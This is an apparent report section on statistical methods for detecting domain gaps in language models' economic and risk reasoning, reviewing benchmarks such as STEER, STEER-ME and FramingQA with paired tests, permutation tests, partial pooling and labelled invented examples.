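Whether a gap is real depends partly on the claim. If a tester only wants to know how a model did on these particular questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. But the claim is usually about medical decisions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, bases its approach on this difference. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the paper distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different calculations. The tests below concern the wider population.

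The cheapest improvement is to compare matched questions pair by pair. Here are invented results for 100 independent pairs, each with a finance version and a medical version:

| | Medicine right | Medicine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Finance right** | 68 | 12 |
| **Finance wrong** | 2 | 18 |

The model scores 80% in finance and 70% in medicine. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.061, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 22 points, so there may be no difference. But on 86 of the 100 pairs, the model was either right in both domains or wrong in both. The difference comes entirely from the other 14 pairs, of which the model got 12 right only in finance and 2 right only in medicine. The paired standard error is √((0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²)/100) = 0.036, which gives an interval of 3 to 17 points. Miller recommends this method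 for comparing two models on the same questions, and the arithmetic is the same for one model in two domains.

A tester can use the same reasoning to work out how many questions a test needs. Suppose accuracy is around 0.75 and the correlation between paired answers is 0.5. At the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 150 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference, and about 590 for a 5-point difference. If the differences within a template are as correlated as in the earlier example, the tester needs 4.8 times as many pairs in both cases.

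If the model's answers vary from run to run, asking each question several times also reduces the variance of its average score, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, and more repeats can cut it by at most two thirds in total. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to remove this noise, because that can change the model's accuracy and make its average scores differ more from question to question.

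**Resampling by template** accounts for the correlation. A template family consists of one original template and its versions in every domain. The tester draws families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, keeping all the questions in each family, and then recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences forms a 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by resampling whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. The method is unreliable with as few as five families.

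Resampling works for a difference between two domains that the tester named in advance, but not for the gap or the spread, because it adds a second round of noise to scores that are already noisy. In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, the model performed equally well on 100 groups, yet the 95% intervals never contained the true variance. Their corrected variance estimate also failed until they corrected it again for the noise from resampling. On real census data, an income classifier's true positive rate appeared to differ by race and age under the uncorrected intervals, while the doubly corrected intervals were compatible with no difference.

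**A permutation test** can handle the gap itself. The idea is to find out how large the gap would be if the domain labels meant nothing:

1. Calculate the gap from the real data.
2. Within each template family, shuffle the domain labels, moving all the answers from one template together.
3. Recalculate the gap, again as the average minus whichever domain is now lowest.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

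If 1% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.01. The comparison is fair because the shuffled data are just as likely to produce a low minimum by chance. With only two domains and five families, there are 32 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625, however bad the model is at medicine.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that a permutation test is exact only if the groups have the same distribution when there is no effect. If two groups have the same average but different variability, the test can produce too many false alarms. This problem doesn't arise with independent right-or-wrong answers, because their accuracy determines their variability, but it can arise with template averages. For example, a model could average 75% in both finance and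 medicine while its medical scores vary much more from one template to the next. Dividing each difference by its standard error, and recalculating the difference and the standard error in every shuffle, largely solves this when there are enough templates.

A tester who runs the test on all 49 STEER elements at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms per model. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the p-value threshold to about 0.001. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) makes the same point about ranking models. With six models and 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, sound claims about which model was better required both pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

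**Partial pooling** gives a better estimate of each domain's accuracy by moving it toward the average. How far it moves depends on how noisy the score is:

estimate = Ā + w(A_d − Ā), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE_d²)

Here τ is the true spread between domains, which the analysis has to estimate. Suppose the average is 0.75, medicine scores 0.60 and τ is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.043, the estimate for medicine is 0.66. With a standard error of 0.095, it is 0.72, because a low score from five templates is weak evidence. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) apply a fuller version of this idea to benchmarks with domains, subdomains and individual questions. They argue that analyzing each domain separately leads to overstated claims about where a model is strong or weak.

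I would not rely on partial pooling alone for a safety decision. The formula works best when true accuracies cluster around the average. If a model is fine in nine domains and terrible in the tenth, pooling will make the tenth look better than it is. With only five domains, τ is also hard to estimate.

The most convincing check is to test the worst domain again on fresh questions. If medicine came last, the tester writes new template families and compares medicine with the other domains again, without looking for a new worst domain. If the first result was luck, the new medical score should be about average. Putting new numbers in the old templates isn't enough, because a badly worded template would cause the same errors again. With 40 new families and five questions per domain in each, the standard error in the running example would be 0.041, less than half the error with five templates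 of 20 questions. The new score is a fair estimate for medicine, though another domain may really be worse.

Failing to find a gap doesn't show that there is none. To show that any gap is too small to matter, the tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin on either side of zero. An interval from −2 to 3 points would rule out a 5-point difference between medicine and finance, while one from −12 to 14 would rule out very little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests like this.

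### What STEER-ME's analysis of variance can show

An analysis of variance divides the variation in a set of scores among the factors that might explain it. Raman and colleagues ran one on five models' STEER-ME results. Their factors included the domain, the perspective, the combination of element and question type, whether they had replaced an option with "No other option is correct," and, for four of the models, whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

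Domain explained only about 0.3% of the variation for OpenAI's o1-preview and less than 0.01% for the other four models. All the factors together left between 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 91% (o1-preview) of the variation unexplained. Since the questions also differed in wording, which was not one of the factors, the researchers inferred that most of the remainder came from rewording.

Unexplained variation doesn't show that rewording affects a model's answers. A model with a 75% chance of getting any question right, whatever its wording, would get a quarter of its answers wrong, and no factor could predict which. The analysis would leave essentially all of the variation unexplained, even though rewording had no effect. The unexplained variation also includes the effect of different numbers, since some random values make for harder arithmetic. To measure the effect of rewording, a tester would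 have to put the same numbers into several wordings, collect several answers to each, and include wording as a factor.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable models' reasoning is, treats unexplained variation more carefully. Its analysis included the difficulty of each question, how each system did on each question, and differences between repeated runs. About a quarter of the variation remained, and the paper calls it unexplained instead of assigning it a cause.

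More seriously for domain robustness, the analysis looked only at the main effect of domain, which is the average effect over all elements. If a model is 30 points worse in medicine on one element out of 30 and equally good everywhere else, its medical average falls by only one point. If it is also 30 points better in medicine on another element, the main effect disappears. Such gaps would appear in an interaction between domain and element, but the analysis left that out, so they went into the remainder. Some of the variation that the researchers attributed to rewording may therefore be domain gaps. The benchmark does contain large domain gaps on individual elements, such as those about welfare theorems.

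Interactions can easily be larger than main effects. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, found that on reasoning benchmarks a model's overall strength typically changed its score by about 6 points, while the particular combination of model and benchmark changed it by about 12.

Four of the five printed tables also give exactly the same F-statistic for domain, perspective and element-type (3.0199 for o1-preview, for example). An F-statistic measures how much variation a factor explains relative to the unexplained variation, adjusted for the factor's degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of separate comparisons it involves). Unrelated factors would almost never agree to four decimal places. A likely cause is that the software couldn't separate the factors, which can happen when many combinations of them are missing from the data.

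The table for o1-preview also gives domain 11 degrees of freedom, although ten domains should have nine. The reported p-value of 0.08 is right for one degree of freedom, but with 11 it would be about 0.0005, which would change the conclusion from no clear effect of domain to a very clear one. In GPT-4o's table, the listed factors add up to 2.5% of the variation, but the summary line gives 34% as the share the statistical model explains. The outcome can't have been right-or-wrong accuracy, because the unexplained variance per question for Claude 3 Haiku is 0.35, and for a right-or-wrong score it can hardly exceed 0.25.

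So I put little weight on these tables in either direction. The researchers also observed that accuracy varied little between domains on most elements. That observation doesn't depend on the tables and may well be correct.

### Counting a case only if every version is right

Averages within a domain can also hide inconsistency. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) introduce the FramingQA benchmark, which keeps the facts of a case fixed and asks about it in dozens of ways. In one case, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a national chain, and the task is to identify the legal issue. Some versions ask whether the issue is courts, which is correct, and others ask whether it is consumer law, which the answer key counts as wrong. Some use a negative ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), and some add a premise that favors one of the answers.

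The benchmark has 54,756 questions about 756 cases: 294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 in simulated robotics. The researchers tested nine open models on the text questions. Besides average accuracy, they report a strict score, which counts a case only if the model gets every version right. The table shows the range across the models.

| | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
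| **Average accuracy** | 52.4–61.0% | 48.0–60.3% |
| **Strict score, versions naming the correct answer or one particular wrong answer** | 1.0–8.3% | 11.1–43.9% |
| **Strict score, all versions** | 0.0% | 1.4–35.2% |

No model got every yes/no version right for even one case, but this is a hard standard to meet because a case has about 63 yes/no versions on average. A model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases, and all of the 33 or so multiple-choice versions right in 18%. The models' average accuracy on the yes/no versions is also close to chance. A model that always answered yes would get about half of them right, since the negative forms reverse the answer, and its strict score would be zero even though framing had no effect on its answers.

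But the errors were not random. Models got some cases right however the researchers asked, and failed repeatedly on others. Kim and colleagues calculated the strict scores they would expect if errors were random. For Llama 3.1 70B on multiple choice, the expected score was less than one in a million, and the actual score was 40%. The main results give 31.1% for the same model, so the two calculations don't match exactly, but both figures are far above chance.

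The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, and all of them had to answer without reasoning first. The results may not hold for current frontier models, which usually reason before they answer. The results also concern wording more than domain, because the medical cases are not matched versions of the legal or financial ones.

The strict score could still be useful for domains if a tester counted a matched set only when the model got it right in every domain. In the invented finance and medicine results above, the worst-domain accuracy is 70% and the strict score is 68%, so the model also solved nearly all of its correctly answered medicine problems in their finance versions. If its errors in the two domains had been unrelated, the strict score would have been 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. The strict score can never be higher than the worst-domain accuracy on the same matched sets, and adding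 domains can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Comparing two models' strict scores is therefore fair only if both models answered the same sets in the same domains.

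## Where the largest gaps have been found

The gaps that stood out in STEER were in medicine, while the largest gaps in STEER-ME were in technology. These results don't contradict each other, because the two benchmarks tested mostly different skills on different models. But they make it hard to name one subject in which language models in general are weakest.

### STEER's medical results

For STEER, Raman and colleagues tested 14 models on 134,750 questions. GPT-4 Turbo answered 63.61% correctly, with a normalized score of 0.33. Together, these figures imply that random guessing would have scored roughly 46%, because many questions had few options. Leyton-Brown adds that no model did consistently better than guessing above grade 9 out of 13. None of these models is newer than early 2024, so the scores are out of date.

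The researchers plotted worst-domain scores against average scores. Scores varied most on avoiding the sunk cost fallacy, which GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled with in medical projects. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on maximizing expected utility also varied widely and were lowest for medical treatments.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also made sunk cost errors outside medicine. In one of Leyton-Brown's examples, you have spent $800,000 on new software, a competitor has cut the software's potential revenue to $400,000, and staying in the market would cost another $650,000. Continuing would lose a further $250,000, so the correct choice is to abandon the software. The model wrote that investing would lead to the smaller loss, $400,000 against $450,000. Both figures are wrong, since the total loss is $1,050,000 if you continue and $800,000 if you stop. The benchmark counts this as a failure to ignore sunk costs, but it could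 just as well be bad arithmetic, and so could some of the medical errors.

GPT-4 Turbo's errors on treatments had a different character. Its answers became noisier, but they leaned neither toward the riskier treatment nor away from it. To see the difference, suppose that the safer treatment is correct in half of the questions and the riskier one in the other half:

- A model that guesses on 40% of the questions and calculates correctly on the rest will score about 80% on both halves.
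- A model that always calculates correctly, but in 40% of cases picks the safer treatment anyway, will score 100% where the safer treatment is correct and about 60% where the riskier one is.

Both models average 80%, and GPT-4 Turbo's errors looked more like the guesser's. Still, opposite preferences can cancel out in the overall results. A model might avoid risk in questions about surgery and take risks in questions about new drugs, and only a breakdown by template would show this.

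The project's accounts also differ about where GPT-4 Turbo was weakest. In the talk, Leyton-Brown singles out job-market problems, such as the choice between Jobs P and Q, but in the paper, medicine ranks last on the same skill. Both can be true if jobs came second to last. The results may also come from different rounds of testing, since Leyton-Brown cites 735,000 test questions in the talk.

### Worst domains on the certainty effect

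The talk also names the worst domains on another element, avoiding the certainty effect, which is the tendency to overvalue an outcome because it is certain. Suppose you prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Now divide both probabilities by four, so that the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people switch to the $4,000, but no utility function can justify both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, then:

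- preferring the sure $3,000 requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)
- preferring the 20% chance of $4,000 requires 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000), which means u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000)

This element has an advantage for comparing domains because it does not require assuming risk neutrality. In principle, a cautious model and a bold one can both pass if each is consistent.

Leyton-Brown's chart compares three domains: gambling, the job market and medicine. Of its eight labels for worst domains, five are medicine, three are the job market and none is gambling. Eight labels are weak evidence of a pattern. If each were drawn at random from the three domains, some domain would come up at least five times in 26% of cases, and at least one would be missing in 12%. The evidence is weaker still if the models answered the same questions, because one confusing medical template could then lower the accuracy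 of several models. The chart is therefore a reason to test medicine and jobs against gambling again, but not much more.

### What the missing figures leave open

The STEER paper's text doesn't give accuracy for any single domain, so readers can't calculate the domain gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo on sunk costs or for GPT-4 Turbo on expected utility. The gaps could be 15 points or 50. The difference matters because, by the rough calculation above, the largest gap among so many results could reach 14 to 30 points by chance.

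Readers also cannot tell whether medicine was far behind the next-worst domain or only a point or two below it, or how many of the other models had the same weakness. Scores for each grade would show whether the medical questions were simply harder.

The remaining observation, which covers two models and two skills, is a good reason to look at medicine, but it isn't enough to estimate how much worse models performed in that domain.

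### STEER-ME and the welfare theorems

For STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues tested 27 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, across the benchmark's ten domains. Accuracy varied little between domains on most elements. The largest gaps were on two elements about the welfare theorems. The first welfare theorem states that the outcome of a perfectly competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The second states that a competitive market can reach any Pareto efficient outcome if people start with the right distribution of resources.

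Raman and colleagues give three examples, all comparing consumer goods with technology. They don't say which of the two theorems the figures are for.

| Model | Accuracy in consumer goods minus accuracy in technology |
|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.657 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 0.48 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.278 |

These are differences between two named domains, and the domain gaps could be much smaller. The welfare questions exclude gambling, which leaves at most nine domains. If consumer goods was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best domain and technology its worst, the domain gap would depend on the other seven. It would be 58 points if the model did as well in all seven as in consumer goods, but only 7 points if it did as badly in all seven as in technology.

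The unit is also uncertain. Raman and colleagues report most of their results as normalized accuracy but don't specify the unit here. On four-option questions, a normalized difference of 0.657 equals 49 percentage points of exact-match accuracy, 0.48 equals 36 points, and 0.278 equals 21 points.

The largest difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test had 21,000 questions for 35 elements, or about 60 per domain on each element if they were divided evenly. If the answers were as strongly correlated as in the earlier example with templates of 20 questions, the standard error of a difference between two domains would be at most about 20 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's difference is about three times that, or two and a half times if the figure is normalized. GPT-4o mini's difference could easily be due to chance, especially since the researchers chose these cases because the differences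 were large.

The models were more likely to recognize an economics problem and apply textbook principles when the question was about apples, chairs or mugs. When it was about technology, they often failed to understand the question and equivocated.

A model that hesitates to call a technology market efficient may be right about the real world, though. The first welfare theorem doesn't apply if firms have market power or if trades have side effects that nobody pays for. A few large firms dominate many technology markets, and a product such as a messaging app becomes more useful to each person as others join. The answer key is reliable only if the question states that the market is perfectly competitive and has no such side effects. If it does, hesitating is an error, and the gap reflects a failure to apply a known principle in an unfamiliar setting.

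Details unrelated to the domain can have effects of similar size. On an element that involves adding up many consumers' demand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% to 72% when the correct answer had six digits instead of five. Raman and colleagues suggest that large answers lead the model to do the addition more carefully. If realistic quantities differ between domains, say millions of phone users but only hundreds of hospital beds, a gap caused by the number of digits could be mistaken for a gap between domains. This is less of a worry for the welfare theorems, which test concepts more than calculation.

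STEER-ME does not identify medicine as the worst domain on any element. This is evidence against the idea that models reason badly about anything medical. It is weaker evidence against STEER's result, because most of STEER-ME is about demand, production and prices. For example, a question about a clinic's demand for gloves counts as medical in STEER-ME, though it involves no patient or risky treatment.

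The finding of little variation also rests on uneven testing. Raman and colleagues used all 35 elements for GPT-4o, its mini version, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 20 for the open models and 13 for o1-preview, the most accurate model. They give no welfare-theorem gap for GPT-4o or o1-preview, so their examples don't show whether the strongest models they tested had the same problem.

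### Perceived risk and action in three domains

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) presented decisions in three domains to 100 people and six models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.

In the medical task, the model receives a patient's symptoms and vital signs, rates the severity of the condition, and assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which emergency departments use to decide who needs care first. In the financial task, it receives noisy market signals, rates the risk, and chooses an investment strategy. In the third task, it steers a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, rating the danger before deciding how much risk to take.

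Two models can choose differently because they estimate the risk differently or because they respond differently to the same estimate. The researchers can separate these causes by asking for a risk rating before each decision. For example, if both models rate a patient's risk at 0.7 but only one takes the cautious option, they differ in how they respond to risk.

Let x be the perceived risk, from 0 to 1, and let E(x) be the decision that a model makes on average at that level, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). Sun and colleagues estimate E(x) with an ordered logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. Two numbers come out of it. Risk sensitivity is how steeply decisions become more cautious as perceived risk rises. Risk attitude is the area under the curve:

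attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A model's attitude is its average decision over all levels of perceived risk. For example, a model that chooses 5 until the risk reaches 0.4, and 1 after that, has an attitude of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. A model that switches from 5 to 1 at a risk of 0.7 has an attitude of 3.8, so it is bolder.

The six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in triage and investment. Grok 4 was the most cautious model in both tasks but the boldest in drone navigation, where the other five kept the same order.

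Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a stable risk attitude. They measure agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. W is 1.00, but only because they excluded Grok 4 after seeing that it didn't fit. With all six models, W is 0.62, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The agreement between triage and investment is much firmer, since it holds with Grok 4 included.

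Models can keep the same ranking across domains even if they treat the domains differently. If every model were one step more cautious in triage than in investment, the ranking would not change. Each model's curves were broadly similar across tasks but not perfectly aligned. Their levels are difficult to compare directly because one step on a triage scale has no obvious equivalent in an investment portfolio. Risk sensitivity was less stable, and the order of the models on it changed from task to task. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's.

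The researchers repeated each of three conditions per task 30 times to check whether decisions were consistent. They grouped trials with similar ratings of risk and measured how often a model made its most common decision within a group. The table shows the results, with the domain gap calculated as it was for accuracy.

| | Drone navigation | Triage | Investment | Least consistent in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
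| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 99% | 100% | 100% | Drone navigation | 1 point |
| **GPT-5.2** | 89% | 91% | 83% | Investment | 5 points |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 100% | 93% | 96% | Triage | 3 points |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 94% | 100% | 70% | Investment | 18 points |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 100% | 100% | 86% | Investment | 9 points |
| **Grok 4** | 78% | 66% | 97% | Triage | 14 points |

The weakest domain differs by model. Gemini 3 Pro was perfectly consistent in triage and erratic in investment, while Grok 4 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Averaged over the six models, consistency was lowest in investment, at 89%, compared with 92% in triage and 93% in drone navigation.

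The models' risk ratings show the same pattern. Under identical conditions, the ratings varied most in drone navigation for three models, in investment for the other three, and in triage for none. The most extreme case was Qwen3-Max, whose ratings in drone navigation had a standard deviation equal to 52% of their average, compared with 1.5% in investment. Part of that contrast could come from the measure, because dividing by the average magnifies small differences when the ratings are low.

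The smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. The measure is also flawed because it treats trials with similar ratings as if the ratings were equal, so a model that responds sharply to small changes in perceived risk will look inconsistent. Sun and colleagues think this explains most of the variation in triage for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, but not for Grok 4.

These numbers don't measure accuracy, and as with the coherence tests described earlier, a model can be consistent but wrong. But erratic behavior in a domain is a reason not to trust the model there.

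### Newer models and sunk costs

Later experiments on sunk costs give mixed results, depending largely on how the researchers set up the test. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The test compared how often the model continued a failing project with and without a sentence about past investment. Bose used a textbook scenario and an invented one, sometimes told the model which bias the experiment was about, and varied its personality with a one-sentence description. The difference was exactly zero in nine of the 12 combinations and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others, compared with about 35 points for people.

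The result is clear, but the test was easy. The scenarios state that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it is more cost-effective, so the model doesn't have to compare numbers as it must in STEER. A model that always abandoned projects would also pass, since continuing was never the better choice. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, and neither was medical.

Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk cost effects in eight models. For most of the 11 biases in that study, the wording of the prompt added more uncertainty than random variation between answers did. So a difference between two domains measured with only one prompt in each may disappear when the prompts are reworded.

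Sunk costs seem to cause more trouble when a model has been doing the work itself. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied models that answer questions by searching small collections of fictional documents. They inserted ten earlier steps into each model's history that either followed a dead end or were neutral work of the same length. They then recorded whether the model switched to a productive line of search within its next 12 actions.

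Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end. The reduction was 3.6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, has no results for this part of the study because its safety layer blocked the made-up histories.

It is debatable whether this is the sunk cost fallacy. Classic research on people links the fallacy to personal responsibility for a failing choice, but describing the same dead-end work as someone else's made no detectable difference to switching. The models may have just continued whatever their history was about. The practical problem for a user is similar, because the model spends more effort on a path that has already failed. All the documents were fictional and the researchers did not compare subjects, so we can't tell from this study whether the problem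 is worse in medicine.

Other work suggests that newer models are not closer to the textbook answer in every kind of decision. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested whether models persist with goals that would be better abandoned. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while other models ranged across extremes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

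Mikaelson and colleagues' earlier result on gambles is more encouraging. The story around a gamble had little effect on several newer models, though Claude Opus 5 was an exception. But a model can be equally willing to take risks in every domain and still get the calculation wrong in one of them.

The table below puts the main domain results side by side. The last two rows are about consistency, not accuracy.

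| Element | Model | Worst domain | Size of gap | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding the sunk cost fallacy** | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Medical projects | Not given in the paper's text | Weak: no figures, and chosen from many results |
| **Maximizing expected utility** | GPT-4 Turbo | Medical treatments | Not given in the paper's text | Weak: no figures, and the talk stresses jobs instead |
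| **Avoiding the certainty effect** | Several, with eight labels in all | Medicine (5 labels), job market (3) | Not given as a number | Weak: few labels and only three domains |
| **Welfare theorems** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Technology, compared with consumer goods | 0.657 between the two | Moderate: too large for chance, but the answer key may be open to dispute |
| **Welfare theorems** | Claude 3 Haiku | Technology, compared with consumer goods | 0.48 between the two | Weak to moderate: probably not chance alone |
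| **Welfare theorems** | GPT-4o mini | Technology, compared with consumer goods | 0.278 between the two | Weak: could be chance |
| **Consistency of risk decisions** | Gemini 3 Pro | Investment | 18 points | Moderate: 90 trials per domain, but only three conditions |
| **Consistency of risk decisions** | Grok 4 | Triage | 14 points | Moderate: same limits, and its ratings of risk were also unstable |

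## Uneven coverage in training as an explanation

Economics exercises tend to be about apples and mugs. A language model that learns economics partly from such exercises may do worse when the same problem is about software or surgery. On this explanation, the model's accuracy depends on how often a kind of problem appears together with a subject in the training text, not on how often the subject appears by itself.

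### How a rare pairing could lead to a wrong answer

In pretraining, a model learns to predict which words come next. Suppose most of the sunk cost exercises in its training text are about companies. The mechanism would then work like this:

1. A question about a failing company project resembles those exercises, so the model is likely to continue with the calculation they contain.
2. A question about a failing medical project resembles other kinds of text, such as clinical advice and health news.
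3. The model is therefore more likely to continue as those texts do, perhaps with a discussion of patients' needs.
4. It may reason well from there, but about a different problem.

Medicine takes up a great deal of any large collection of text, so it may seem odd to call its coverage thin. But most medical writing contains no sunk cost exercises, and it can even make the problem worse by strengthening the other reading. Here is a toy calculation with invented counts:

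| | Business | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost exercises** | 5,000 | 50 |
| **Other texts about whether to continue something** | 45,000 | 500,000 |
| **Odds that such a text is an exercise** | 1 to 9 | 1 to 10,000 |

Suppose the wording of a question is 1,000 times as common in exercises as in other texts. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds that the question is an exercise by 1,000. The odds become 111 to 1 (99%) for the business question and 1 to 10 (9%) for the medical question, although medicine has ten times as much text. If the question also names the method, and the full wording is a million times as common in exercises, the medical odds rise to 100 to 1. Training a language model to predict the next word favors behavior that roughly matches such counts, although the model doesn't keep them.

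### Recognizing the problem and computing the answer

A model that fails to recognize a sunk cost problem needs different help from one that recognizes it and subtracts wrongly. To tell these failures apart, a tester can ask the hospital question from the first section in three ways:

- **Story alone.** The question describes the project and asks whether to continue.
- **Story with the method named.** It adds an instruction to ignore the money already spent and compare the remaining cost with the expected revenue.
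- **Numbers alone.** It asks whether receiving $700,000 and paying $800,000 gives a gain or a loss.

Suppose the results, again invented, look like this:

| | Company project | Hospital project |
|---|---|---|
| **Story alone** | 92% | 66% |
| **Method named** | 95% | 93% |
| **Numbers alone** | 97% | 97% |

The model can do the arithmetic and find the right numbers in a medical story, so its main problem is choosing the right calculation. If naming the method had left the hospital score at 66%, the problem would be applying the method to a medical story.

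STEER allows part of this comparison because it tests arithmetic and probability as separate elements. STEER-ME describes "near-miss" answers, in which a model solved a simpler or different economic problem than the one in the question, which looks like a failure of recognition. On deadweight loss, the value that a market loses when it trades too little or too much, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently recognized the topic but used incorrect formulas and misinterpreted marginal cost.

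A model can also compute correctly and then fail to use the result, as GPT-4 Turbo did with Jobs P and Q. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) found a similar failure in eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The models repeatedly chose between a safe bond and a risky stock after seeing an irrelevant image. They chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones, yet their stated probabilities that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models. Naming the method might not help with this kind of error, because the model already has the relevant number.

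Some evidence suggests that naming the method helps in general. The blog post *Your AI Has Opinions About Money* (2026) reports that a short instruction to decide like a rational investor using expected utility significantly reduced biased answers, while longer instructions made no difference or did harm. This evidence is secondhand and concerns biases in general, not gaps between domains.

If a model does better when the question names the method, that doesn't prove that uneven coverage caused its earlier errors. The original question may have been unclear about what to maximize, or the model may have avoided giving medical advice but still done the calculation when asked for one. The next section describes the further experiment needed to separate coverage from caution.

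### What the explanation predicts

If uneven coverage causes domain gaps, four things should follow.

- **Gaps should appear before alignment training.** A base model, which has had only pretraining, should already do worse on rare pairings.
- **Accuracy should follow the pairing.** A model should do badly on a rare pairing even in a subject with plenty of text, and well on a common pairing in an obscure subject.
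- **Harmless subjects should have gaps too.** Nobody trains a model to be careful about furniture, so a gap there would need another explanation than caution.
- **Examples from the weak domain should help.** A few solved medical problems in the prompt would supply the pairing that training lacked.

### Reasoning that depends on content

The oldest relevant evidence comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked which two cards could show that the rule is false. The answer is D and 7, but most people pick D and 3. In another version, the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people correctly pick beer and 16, though the logic is the same.

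In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave five models of that period new versions of such problems. Three did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the other two showed a non-significant difference in the same direction. The researchers also tested the models on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, if all students read, and some people who read write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays. People often accept this argument because its conclusion is believable. All five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

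The study supports the first prediction. Flan-PaLM 2, which had extra training in following instructions, performed much like the base model PaLM 2-L, so the effect did not depend on that training. The study partly supports the fourth prediction. Solved examples in the prompt improved accuracy slightly, and more on the easier tasks, but did not remove the effect.

But content effects differ somewhat from coverage effects. Some models handled rules with made-up nouns better than arbitrary rules with real words, and the PaLM 2 models sometimes handled them about as well as realistic rules. If rarity were the only problem, made-up words should have been the hardest. In the toy calculation above, though, a made-up subject would have no other texts to suggest a different reading, so competition between readings may matter more than rarity. Content can also interfere after a model has understood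 the question. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) found that models accurately translated sentences into formal logic even when the sentences were false or fictional, but struggled to reason from them without help.

More recent work has reduced the effect, at least in specialized systems. A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, tested whether systems could judge syllogisms without being swayed by plausibility. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the content effect (CE) averages two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible ones. The final score is

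accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

so even a small bias is expensive. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports 100% accuracy and no bias on three of the four subtasks. On the fourth, which added distracting premises in several languages, accuracy of 89.06% and a bias of 2.89 points gave a score of only 37.78.

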